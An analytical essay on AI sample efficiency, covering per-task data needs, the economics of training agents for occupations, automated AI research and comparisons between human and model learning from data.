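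How much data this would save depends on how quickly the amount needed for each new task falls. Suppose the first task takes 1,000 examples and the kth takes 1,000 / kᵃ, where a measures how much earlier training helps. The table applies this formula to the 18,796 task requirements in O\*NET.

| Value of a | Examples for the 100th task | Examples for the last task | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
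| 0 (no help from earlier tasks) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 18.8 million |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7 | 273,000 |
| 1 | 10 | fewer than 1 | 10,400 |

When a is 0, every task needs the same number of examples, as in the strictest form of Patel's view. When a is 0.5, the total number of examples is 69 times smaller, yet the developer still needs 100 for the hundredth task. An observer at that point would see companies hiring experts for one skill after another and might conclude that models were not generalising. Patel's evidence from job listings is therefore compatible with a future in which new tasks need few examples.

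The real curve may not be this smooth. Developers tend to start with tasks that are easy to copy and check, so later tasks may have less in common with the earlier ones. Practice on reconciliations might greatly reduce the data needed to learn payroll but barely help with negotiation. The data needed for each additional task could then fall for years and rise again when developers reach the less structured parts of a job.

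As evidence for the hypothesis, the same reader pointed out that Claude was getting better at Pokémon, apparently without training on the game. But a better score on an untrained task does not show how many examples the model would need to master it, and the improvement could also come from better vision or a longer context window. A direct test would vary how many kinds of task a model trains on, then count the examples it needs to reach a fixed standard in a new occupation. Outsiders cannot easily work this out from commercial models, because companies do not disclose their training tasks. Experiments on transfer offer some evidence, but most compare scores before and after training without counting the examples needed to learn the next task.

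### Greenblatt's objection

Barnett and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to have a breakthrough comparable to GPT-3. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, doubted that better environments would speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. He argued that companies had been improving their environments all along, that these improvements probably produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvements would be needed just to keep up that pace.

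Greenblatt thinks steady trends in AI usually consist of many separate advances, each of which looks to the people working on it like a reason to expect a jump. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and possibly the scaling of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. By his count, then, Barnett and colleagues are predicting something that happens about once a decade. He doesn't rule it out, and he expects environment quality to matter a great deal. He calculated that $1 billion, which a large developer could afford, would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

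One possible reply is that developers had increased the computing power for reinforcement learning but used poor tasks, so past results are weak evidence of what good tasks would do. Greenblatt considered this and found little public evidence for it. Kourabi and Patel later gave some support to his account of the trend. They reported that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they credited major gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning was already driving progress before anyone had trained on the scale that Barnett and colleagues describe. There could still be a threshold at much greater breadth, but nobody has shown where it would be.

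Another reply is that models will soon build the environments themselves. Greenblatt expected AI help to grow gradually, and guessed that it might take about three years before models could build high-quality environments mostly on their own. Automation has since moved quickly for at least one type of environment. About a year after he wrote, agents in Yang, Bao and colleagues' project prepared the software, wrote the tests and fixed their own failures. But people still designed the process and chose program reproduction as the task. An agent that can turn thousands of repositories into similar exercises may not be able to invent a good exercise for an accountant.

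Greenblatt's objection is about the speed of progress, so it doesn't contradict the claim that agents will need less data to learn new tasks. The data needed for each new task could fall steadily while overall progress stayed on trend, because developers would move on to harder work. The objection is stronger against the prediction of a sudden GPT-3 moment, which requires broad training to produce a larger jump than the improvements developers were already making.

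## The view that inefficient learners can still automate work

Patel disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about how much data each new task will take, but even if Patel is right, automation may not have to wait for a better learner. A developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, so it can afford to spend far more on teaching a model than anyone would spend on teaching a person. This argument could hold even if nobody ever invents a better learner. AI systems that learn poorly may also be good enough at AI research to invent one that learns well, though this is a forecast of a discovery.

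### When the cost of learning pays off

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train this person, because they would grow old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. A model that learns just as inefficiently can still be worth training because thousands of copies can work at once.

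Whether it is worth training depends on how much work the copies do. Let F be the cost of the data and training that add an occupation to an existing model, and Q the number of hours of human work that agents then take over. Let c be the running cost of an agent for each of those hours, and w the hourly cost of employing a person. Agents are cheaper than people when

F/Q + c < w.

F/Q is each hour's share of the cost of learning. Suppose F is $1 billion, w is $40 and c is $5. Each hour then saves $35, so agents must work about 29 million hours, or 14,300 work-years, to cover the cost of learning. The United States has well over a million accountants and auditors, so agents would reach that total in a year by doing about 1 percent of the profession's work.

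F covers only the marginal cost of the occupation, since the developer spreads the cost of pretraining over every use of the model. Even on Patel's view of marginal data, the threshold may be low. O\*NET lists about 20 task requirements per occupation. If each needed 1,000 practice tasks at $1,000 each, the data would cost $20 million, and one training run would add about $10 million at the $480 per task that Erdil and colleagues assume. Agents would recover the $30 million after about 430 work-years. The true cost could be many times higher, since one requirement, such as preparing tax returns, covers many separate skills, but agents could still recover it in a large occupation.

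The next table shows the most a developer could spend on an occupation before agents cost more than people. It assumes that agents take over all of the work and that the training stays useful for three years.

| People in the occupation | Most the developer could spend | Practice tasks this would buy, with computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $210 billion | 142 million |
| 10,000 | $2.1 billion | 1.4 million |
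| 100 | $21 million | 14,000 |
| 1 | $210,000 | 140 |

In a large occupation, the running cost matters more than the cost of learning. If a person has to spend 45 minutes checking each hour of an agent's work, c rises from $5 to $35, and it takes 100,000 work-years to recover the billion dollars. If checking takes 55 minutes, agents cost more than people no matter how many hours they work. An agent that learned from too little data would probably make more mistakes and need more checking, so reducing F can raise c.

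How long the training stays useful also matters. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers reuse both environments and saved trajectories from earlier runs in later training. Part of F therefore carries over from one model to the next, but not all of it, because tax rules and software change and each new model needs its own training run.

A developer might also fail to recover its investment even if its agents are cheaper than people. If rivals copied the skill within four months, as Patel's account of open models implies, competition would push the price of an agent's work down towards c. To recover $1 billion by then, the developer would need agents doing the work of about 43,000 full-time employees from the first day. Accounting employs enough people for that, but a developer might hesitate to automate an occupation of 20,000 people, even though doing so would save money overall.

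### Small occupations and firm-specific work

Training is easiest to justify for skills that many occupations share. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepts that it makes sense to teach models common tools, such as browsers, once during training. But he objects that most jobs also require company-specific skills, which models have no efficient way to learn.

Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said she had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build a training process for this laboratory's slides, and then another for its next small task.

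Suppose the biologist spends 100 hours a year on these slides. At the same illustrative wage and running cost, an agent would save her laboratory $3,500 a year. If the agent needed 20 labelled slides, at a minute each, she would spend 20 minutes labelling. If it needed 20,000, she would spend 333 hours, which is more than three years of the work the agent was supposed to save. Sample efficiency matters most for small tasks like this, because the agent saves so few hours to offset the time spent labelling.

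In the same essay, Patel says that no predefined set of skills can automate even a single job, because people meet new situations every day. Six months later he was more willing to accept that developers could earn a great deal by automating common tasks. The two statements are compatible, since an accountant could hand every reconciliation to AI and still have a job. Patel expects the same in programming. He said he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

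Companies can also change the work to suit the agent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that language models would transform the economy even if they stayed near their existing level and never learned on the job, because people would gradually build around what the models can do. For example, the laboratories could agree on one way to prepare slides, so that a single model could serve all of them. Standardising a task raises Q in the condition above. Standardisation would take time, and companies would resist it where doing things differently gives them an advantage.

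Developers could also update a model's weights regularly for each user or company. Pathways AI's *Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms* suggests nightly updates, but lists the poor sample efficiency of reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem, since one user supplies so little data. The cost argument is therefore strong only for work that many people do in much the same way.

### The pipeline argument

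Millidge thought that covering every skill with expert data would be slow and extremely expensive. A reader who replied to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and who also suggested the escape-velocity hypothesis, answered that AI companies may do it anyway. The companies already look for valuable skills that their models lack, build environments and collect data to teach those skills, and include the results in the next big training run. The reader argued that repeating this could automate most jobs within a decade or so, although the models would remain far less efficient learners than people.

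The companies are also automating the pipeline. If agents could find the missing skills, build the environments and run the training, the whole company would be a system that acquires skills with little human help. The reader suggested regarding such a company as a general intelligence that learns faster than a person, though less efficiently. Once developers concentrated on mathematics, models went from weak to strong at it in about two years, while a student takes several times as long to make the same progress.

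AI agents that need far more data than a person could still learn a job quickly, because many copies can gather experience in parallel. A reader who replied to Patel's December 2025 essay supposed that agents need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but that tens of thousands of copies collect it. If a person learns a job in one year, 10,000 copies would collect 1,000 years of experience in about five weeks. Adding copies does not shorten the wait for results, however. If it takes a year to find out whether a tax strategy survived an audit, no number of copies can learn from the outcome sooner. The same reader excluded skills such as winning a war, which, like winning an election, agents cannot practise in parallel.

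Another reader of Millidge's essay objected that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. This reader expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at half of the tasks that take a person one to three years, but would reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks that take one to three months. That would not be enough to replace managers, and perhaps not most other workers. A pipeline that adds skills one at a time could produce an agent that does each of an accountant's 20 tasks well but cannot be trusted to run the accounting department for a year.

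The pipeline argument leaves open whether it or Millidge's view is closer to the truth, and how much it would cost to give every major occupation the treatment that mathematics and coding were getting. Under the assumptions above, at $30 million each, the 923 occupations in O\*NET would cost very roughly $28 billion. Even ten times that would be small compared with the wages for all that work, so Millidge's objection about expense looks weak for the common parts of jobs. His doubt that the process would lead suddenly to superintelligence still stands, because the pipeline teaches models skills that people already have.

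### Using automated research to find a better learner

For jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers improve sample efficiency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends a plan of this kind in detail. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly constant. It argues that developers would no longer be using today's learning algorithms by the time they automated the wider economy, so it rejects the objection that they would still need to spend years or decades collecting millions of trajectories for every job.

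The reply depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go poorly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn both games. Researchers developed the Transformer, the architecture behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory. Forethought concludes that a learning algorithm developed inside a data centre would probably work on ordinary jobs too, even if the networks trained there did not.

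These examples support the claim that learning algorithms work in many fields, but most are weak evidence that they learn efficiently. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself to learn chess and had to play millions more to learn Go. Transformers also need a large dataset in each new field. Only the human example shows a learner staying efficient in fields far from the one where it developed, and nobody knows how to reproduce that efficiency.

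Forethought sees several possible routes to such a learner. Developers might find better ways to train a model from scratch, though it is unclear how much training efficiency has improved so far. They might extend in-context learning by letting a model keep its working notes as internal activations, which can hold more information than words. A model could also generate practice data from a small amount of real experience, which would reduce the real data it needs even if the total stayed large. If deep learning turned out to be the obstacle, automated researchers could search for an alternative.

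Researchers would still have to recognise a better learner, and Reed doubts that they could do so inside a data centre, because comparing learning algorithms requires a varied set of real problems. Without one, he expects researchers to select algorithms that do well on tests but badly outside them. He points out that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. If grading is that unreliable in programming, it would be even less reliable for running a company.

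In response, Forethought proposes testing for transfer directly. Researchers could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns specialised accounting software, the online game World of Warcraft and a government's computer systems. They would keep changing it until it did well on tasks not used to develop it, and would also test it on a few real jobs as a further check. Evolution never selected human learning for transfer in this way. The procedure would give good evidence about bookkeeping, where a copy of the software behaves much like the original, but much weaker evidence about persuading a client, because every simulated client would share the simulator's mistakes about how people react.

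### Three kinds of data shortage

Even a rapid period of automated research could run short of data. Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage.

| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Example from accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind it already has | More reconciliations like the ones in the training set |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of a skill that the data already covers | Reconciliations in which an expert explains every correction |
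| Coverage | Data on a skill that the training set does not contain | Records of how someone built a financial model, when the developer has only finished models |

Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to hold back automated research. Its forecast extrapolates software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as using better algorithms or data to reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Researchers can also reuse the same dataset across experiments. But Forethought concedes that insufficient coverage or quality would slow progress.

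Training data coverage becomes a problem once AI systems invent new techniques. Current models learned how the Transformer works from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. No such material exists for a technique that an AI system invented last week. Adding a written explanation to the next model's training data would help only a little, because an inefficient learner needs to see an idea in many contexts. Forethought calls the resulting burden a paradigm tax. AI systems could match human researchers on existing techniques, then fall behind them on techniques that AI systems invent. Developers could have models write a large and varied set of examples, but that uses computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data.

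Data quality becomes a problem once AI models match the best human work. Until then, developers can improve their data by filtering out weak examples and hiring better experts. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Beyond that level, no human expert can supply better examples, so AI systems have to produce better ones than any they have seen. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and because a model can think for a long time about a problem and then train on the result. It still expects data quality to improve more slowly than before.

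Forethought would be surprised if these two effects together more than doubled the length of the explosion. We can roughly check that figure against Patel's experiment with small models, which found 12.0-fold savings from data and 3.7-fold savings from recipes. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about 65 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Progress would then take twice as long if data improved at a quarter of its earlier pace while recipes improved as before, and 2.9 times as long if data stopped improving. Forethought's limit is therefore plausible, but only if AI systems can replace a good part of what human experts now contribute.

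Forethought's claim that progress would still accelerate also assumes that data problems delay each improvement by the same proportion. Suppose that, without data problems, one improvement would take four months and the next would take one. If data problems make each take 50 percent longer, they take six months and six weeks, and the second is still much faster. But if the second took six times as long, because the new techniques were further from anything in the human literature, it would also take six months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect the proportional delay to stay constant, and mentions one way of modelling data quality in which it would shrink, but has no measurements.

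It also sets aside a related problem because that problem concerns computing power. Some improvements in algorithms help only when developers train larger models on more data, which they could not keep doing with a fixed amount of hardware. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an explosion. MIT FutureTech found that most past gains in pretraining efficiency were of this type, so this is a serious qualification whether or not data is also a constraint.

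### Whether research skill needs its own data

The plan requires AI systems to become good at AI research while they are still poor learners. If research is like other occupations, then on Patel's view it will need its own large body of data. Forethought accepts that data shortages might significantly delay this step. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but few records of research taste, meaning good judgement about which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, they may have to record researchers' screens and build training environments for most parts of the job.

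The break-even condition would hardly constrain a developer automating AI research. The field employs few people compared with accounting, but the developer would value faster research far above the researchers' salaries. Because it also owns the workplace, it can record its own staff, study each of an agent's failures and build environments to correct them, without persuading a customer to share private data.

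Feedback on research taste, however, arrives slowly. A developer can score thousands of small experiments a day, but it learns whether an idea works at full scale only when it trains a frontier model, which it does a few times a year at most. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes agents' success on very large software tasks to how easy the results are to check. An agent can write tests and then spend a long time improving its program against them. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, agents can handle work only a half or a third as long as on standard test suites. That gap is modest and does not seem to be growing quickly, which suggests that much of the skill carries over to real research work. It is weaker evidence about agents' ability to choose the right research direction, because that is a small part of most internal tasks.

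Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also thinks the companies' behaviour shows that they have doubts, because they would not need to teach models to make consultants' slides if they expected automated researchers to build an efficient learner soon. That inference is weak, since a company can sell slide-making agents now and use the revenue to pay for research.

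A reader of Forethought's essay put the circularity problem more sharply. Research keeps moving, so an AI's research taste has to keep up with new results, and at first there are only a few to learn from. Keeping up may therefore require the same sample efficiency that automated research was supposed to discover. Forethought replies that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce. AI systems working alone would have to make up for weak judgement with constant testing and very long reasoning, which would be wasteful but might be good enough.

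This makes full automation less important than how much AI speeds up research that people still direct. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, but it could do that by following a known recipe, without any new idea about learning. The reader who replied to Patel supposed that continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and argued that if AI could do nearly all coding within a few years, it might compress the 5 to 15 years left by then into one to three, roughly a fivefold speed-up. Forethought's rough estimate is lower. It expects that when AI systems alone could do as much research as people alone, the two together would make software progress about three times as fast. The same 5 to 15 years would then take about two to five, provided more computing power and faster experiments are what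 the problem needs.

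## Whether the comparison with human learning is fair

Anyone who hopes to find a much better learning algorithm relies on human learning as evidence that one can exist. That evidence is weaker if much of the difference in how much data people and models need comes from comparing unlike things rather than from the way they learn.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words over 18 years, which he gives as roughly 200 million tokens. A frontier model trained on 200 trillion tokens, near the top of Patel's range, would have had a million times as much. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the biggest models lower, at tens of trillions of tokens, and the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek's largest model is 165,000 times a person's total. The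 ratio is enormous either way, but it compares all of a model's training text with only the language a person has heard or read, and it assumes that the person starts from nothing.

### What evolution could have supplied

One objection is that people do not start from nothing, because evolution pretrained them over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so two bits of information, for a total of 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte for each pair.) The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths are the closest thing it has to a model's weights. Even if the whole genome encoded only those strengths, it would hold at most 0.00006 bits for each one, so a person must acquire nearly all of them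 after conception.

The genome could still hold a good learning procedure, since the code that defines and trains a language model is also tiny compared with the weights it produces. Patel thinks evolution probably found the equivalent of good settings and good loss functions, which are the penalties that training tries to reduce. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions mattered more. Inborn curiosity is a plausible example of such a loss function. DeepMind's game-playing system Agent57 received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari games. Earlier systems had failed at several of them because those games rarely award points.

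If evolution gave people a better learning procedure, that would explain why they need less data than models. The comparison would still be fair, because a better procedure would exist and models would lack it. Evolution's trials would correspond more to the work of AI researchers, who also try out many learning procedures, than to a model's training data.

Researchers have tried to give models a useful starting structure by training them on artificial patterns, such as nested brackets or grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule, before training them on ordinary text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier result in which the grids improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 5.4 percent. Most of that gain disappeared when the model trained only on ordinary text started from better random values. With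 the best starting values for each method, the artificial patterns still helped models that then read 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child encounters, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. Inborn structure may therefore matter most to a learner with little data, but the structures tested in the paper are far from explaining a 100,000-fold gap.

### What the senses add

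A count of words leaves out everything else people see, hear and touch. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model has read. He assumed two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours. Extending his assumptions to age 12 raises the ratio to about 170.

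Some of these figures are too high. Measurements of guinea pig retinas by Koch and colleagues in 2006 imply about 10 bits a second for each human fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20 percent. Together the eyes send 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake by age 12. Text corpora have grown to about 40 trillion tokens. At roughly 4 bits of information per token, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this estimate, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model.

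Counting in tokens reverses the result. At Patel's rate of 1 million tokens per hour of video, 105,000 waking hours come to about 105 billion tokens, far fewer than a model is trained on.

| What is counted for the person | Amount | Compared with a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language, to age 18 | 200 million tokens | The model has 200,000 times as much |
| Everything seen and heard, as video tokens, to age 18 | 105 billion tokens | The model has 400 times as much |
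| Signals from the eyes, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | The child has 15 times as much |

The two visual counts differ because the optic nerve carries about 43 billion bits an hour. Spread over a million tokens, that is 43,000 bits per token, compared with 4 bits for a token of text. Most of this detail is of little use to a learner. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on why brains and networks differ, gives the example of someone looking at a computer screen, who sees almost the same thing from one moment to the next. It adds that training models on images as well as text has not greatly changed how quickly they improve with more data.

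Blind and deaf people offer more direct evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data that reaches the brain, though he notes that people dispute how to calculate this. Someone blind from birth would then receive about a hundredth of the usual amount, yet blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is strong evidence against explaining human intelligence by the quantity of sensory data. But a deafblind child still learns about space, objects and other people through touch and movement, and a small amount of that experience may teach as much as a great deal of text.

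### What people already know when they start

Comparisons of how quickly people and machines learn a task often set an experienced adult against a network that starts with random weights. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much an adult's prior experience helps in a simple platform game. They drew keys, ladders and monsters as plain blocks, added blocks that did nothing, used textures to hide which surfaces could bear weight, and in one version turned the game on its side. When they hid the main cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Players moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. In a smaller related game, a reinforcement learning agent that started without prior experience did about as well whether or not the objects looked familiar.

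Prior knowledge therefore made at least a tenfold difference in this game. The full effect is probably larger, because the players still had much knowledge that no one could take away, such as that objects stay where they are and actions have consequences.

The opposite test gives prior knowledge to the machine. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared people with pretrained reasoning models, and with reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch, in a set of unfamiliar games. People solved 76 percent of the levels and took a median of 73 steps to get their first win. The two best reasoning models, both from DeepSeek, came within 10 percentage points of people on most games and needed a similar number of steps. Agents trained from scratch typically needed 10 to 100 times as many. In a game based on Zelda, one of these agents took a median of 23,940 steps, compared with 62 for people. This suggests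 that a model with knowledge from pretraining can learn how a small, unfamiliar game works in about as many steps as a person.

People keep an advantage over agents in games that reward continued improvement. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each of several new games. After a disappointing round, the best students set a new personal record in the next round 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents. The top student also reached higher scores, perhaps because people tried a wider variety of approaches while agents repeated what had worked. But this advantage may not last. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign of learning when models repeatedly played the complex game Earthborne Rangers. Within months, three newer models from Google and Anthropic improved over ten games nearly as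 much as people did, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

### What a larger model could save

The brain may also need less data because it is so large. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given level of performance. If one synapse is equivalent to about one parameter (a single adjustable weight), the brain is about 20 times the size of the 5-trillion-parameter models that Patel takes as typical of the frontier.

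How much data extra size can save follows from an equation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments.

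Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model 1 percent larger costs the same as adding 1 percent more data. At the best split of a fixed budget, both changes must reduce the loss equally, which means that

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The size term A/N^α is therefore β/α times the data term. If the number of parameters now grows without limit, the size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to take its place without changing the loss. It can become 1 + β/α times as large, so the model can reach the same loss with

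(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

times less data. DeepMind's rounded constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5.

DeepMind's constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 original data points from a published chart and found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used another method to extract the chart's data and also found that the original margin of error was far too narrow. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same equation to new experiments on different text. The exponents vary a good deal, but the saving hardly changes.

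| Source of the constants | α | β | Reduction in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

With the corrected constants, a model 20 times larger, about the size of the brain by Patel's figures, would need about a quarter as much data. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, since a factor of about ten cannot explain a gap of thousands or millions. He adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true of the published fits, but for a learner with α and β both equal to 0.1, the same formula would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 1,000.

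The comparison also depends on the model it starts from. Patel assumes a model with the best balance of size and data, which on the corrected constants is about 20 tokens per parameter. His round numbers of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens have exactly that ratio. But developers often train smaller models for longer, because small models are cheaper to run, and much of the data then goes to making up for the model's size. On the corrected constants, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens performs no better than a model of unlimited size would with about 110 billion tokens, which is nearly 180 times less data.

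The formula is also a poor guide to a learner like the brain. DeepMind fitted it to transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, mostly trained on several tokens per parameter. By Patel's figures, the brain has 500,000 synapses for every token of language. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of the recovered data points out of their main fit. The models behind these points had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than others trained with similar computing power. Even in more ordinary conditions, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated to larger training runs.

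The Chinchilla equation also doesn't cover other architectures, other training objectives or text that a model reads more than once. It measures success by how well a model predicts the next token, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even the small GPT-2 already seemed better than people at this. No person reaches a frontier model's loss after 200 million tokens. People gain other abilities from so little language, such as reasoning about a new situation, and the equation has no term for these.

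### Training with little data and ample computing power

Developers have had little reason to get models to learn as much as possible from each token, because new text was easy to get, but this is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 percent a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. They asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, the same amount as in Patel's estimate for a person.

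With the usual methods, when Kim and colleagues repeated the text too often or made the model too large, it soon began to memorise the text and did worse on new text. They got better results by raising weight decay, which keeps weights small and discourages memorising, to about 30 times the usual level. It also helped to train several models separately and average their predictions. Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues estimate that this figure would approach 5.17 with unlimited models of unlimited size. One small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept most of the benefit, so a developer would not have to run the whole group.

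Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took this further with 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and saved a copy of the model each time it settled. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before it. Combining the copies gave the same loss as a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much data, and on three simple question-answering tests the gain was about 16 times. Training went through the text 960 times in all, so the models processed 96 billion tokens. Byrnes has objected to counting such gains in comparisons with people. People take in nothing new while they go over a memory, so replay uses up part of a limited lifetime, whereas a developer can add as many passes as it can pay for. The objection hardly matters to a company short of accounting records, because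 it cares about how many records it has to buy.

These experiments are tiny compared with training a frontier model, and the evidence conflicts on whether the gains would last at larger scales. Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the saving stayed about the same. Qin and colleagues studied plain repetition, with models of up to 600 million parameters and up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text, and found that its value relative to the size of the original text falls as that text grows. In their fit, the most that rereading can add depends almost entirely on the size of the original text. Rereading 200 million tokens is worth at most about 20 further corpora of the same size. The limit is about 4 for 12 billion tokens and would be 0.2 for 20 trillion, which is far beyond anything they tested. If that holds, these methods could help greatly with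 a small collection of specialist data but would do little to reduce the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

A different architecture may learn more from limited text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) tested models on 10 to 100 million words, where making an ordinary transformer larger eventually made it worse. A version that passes its input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters, kept improving. Investors are also funding Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that has no product yet but wants to train AI with less data and computing power. It raised $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.

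Gains of 4 to 16 times would still leave most of the headline gap in place. Dividing 200,000 by 16 gives 12,500.

### Learning to drive

Self-driving cars are the most familiar example of inefficient learning. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving system. Those totals are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's practice.

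The comparison leaves out the 16 years the teenager has spent learning how objects and people move. Patel says that even counting those years, people need at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data. Sixteen years are about 93,000 waking hours. At the same average speed, Tesla's mileage equals 330 million hours of driving, or 3,600 times as many, which fits his claim. Waymo's equals 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as many, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Mileage is a crude measure because a system learns nothing new from most miles on a clear road, and companies drive many of them to carry passengers or to prove that the car is safe. The companies also need a car that drives more reliably than someone with 20 hours of practice.

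The computer in the car is another part of the explanation. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, even if nothing else used the memory. The brain has over 3,000 times as many synapses. Tesla can use much larger models in its data centres to simulate traffic, but the network that steers has to fit in the car. If driving follows an equation like Chinchilla's, a small network needs far more data than a large one to reach a given standard, and could not reach some standards with any amount of data.

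Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of practice with a whole fleet's mileage. In the comparison he considers fair, any known general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would have done this instead of spending years on the approach that Waymo and Tesla took.

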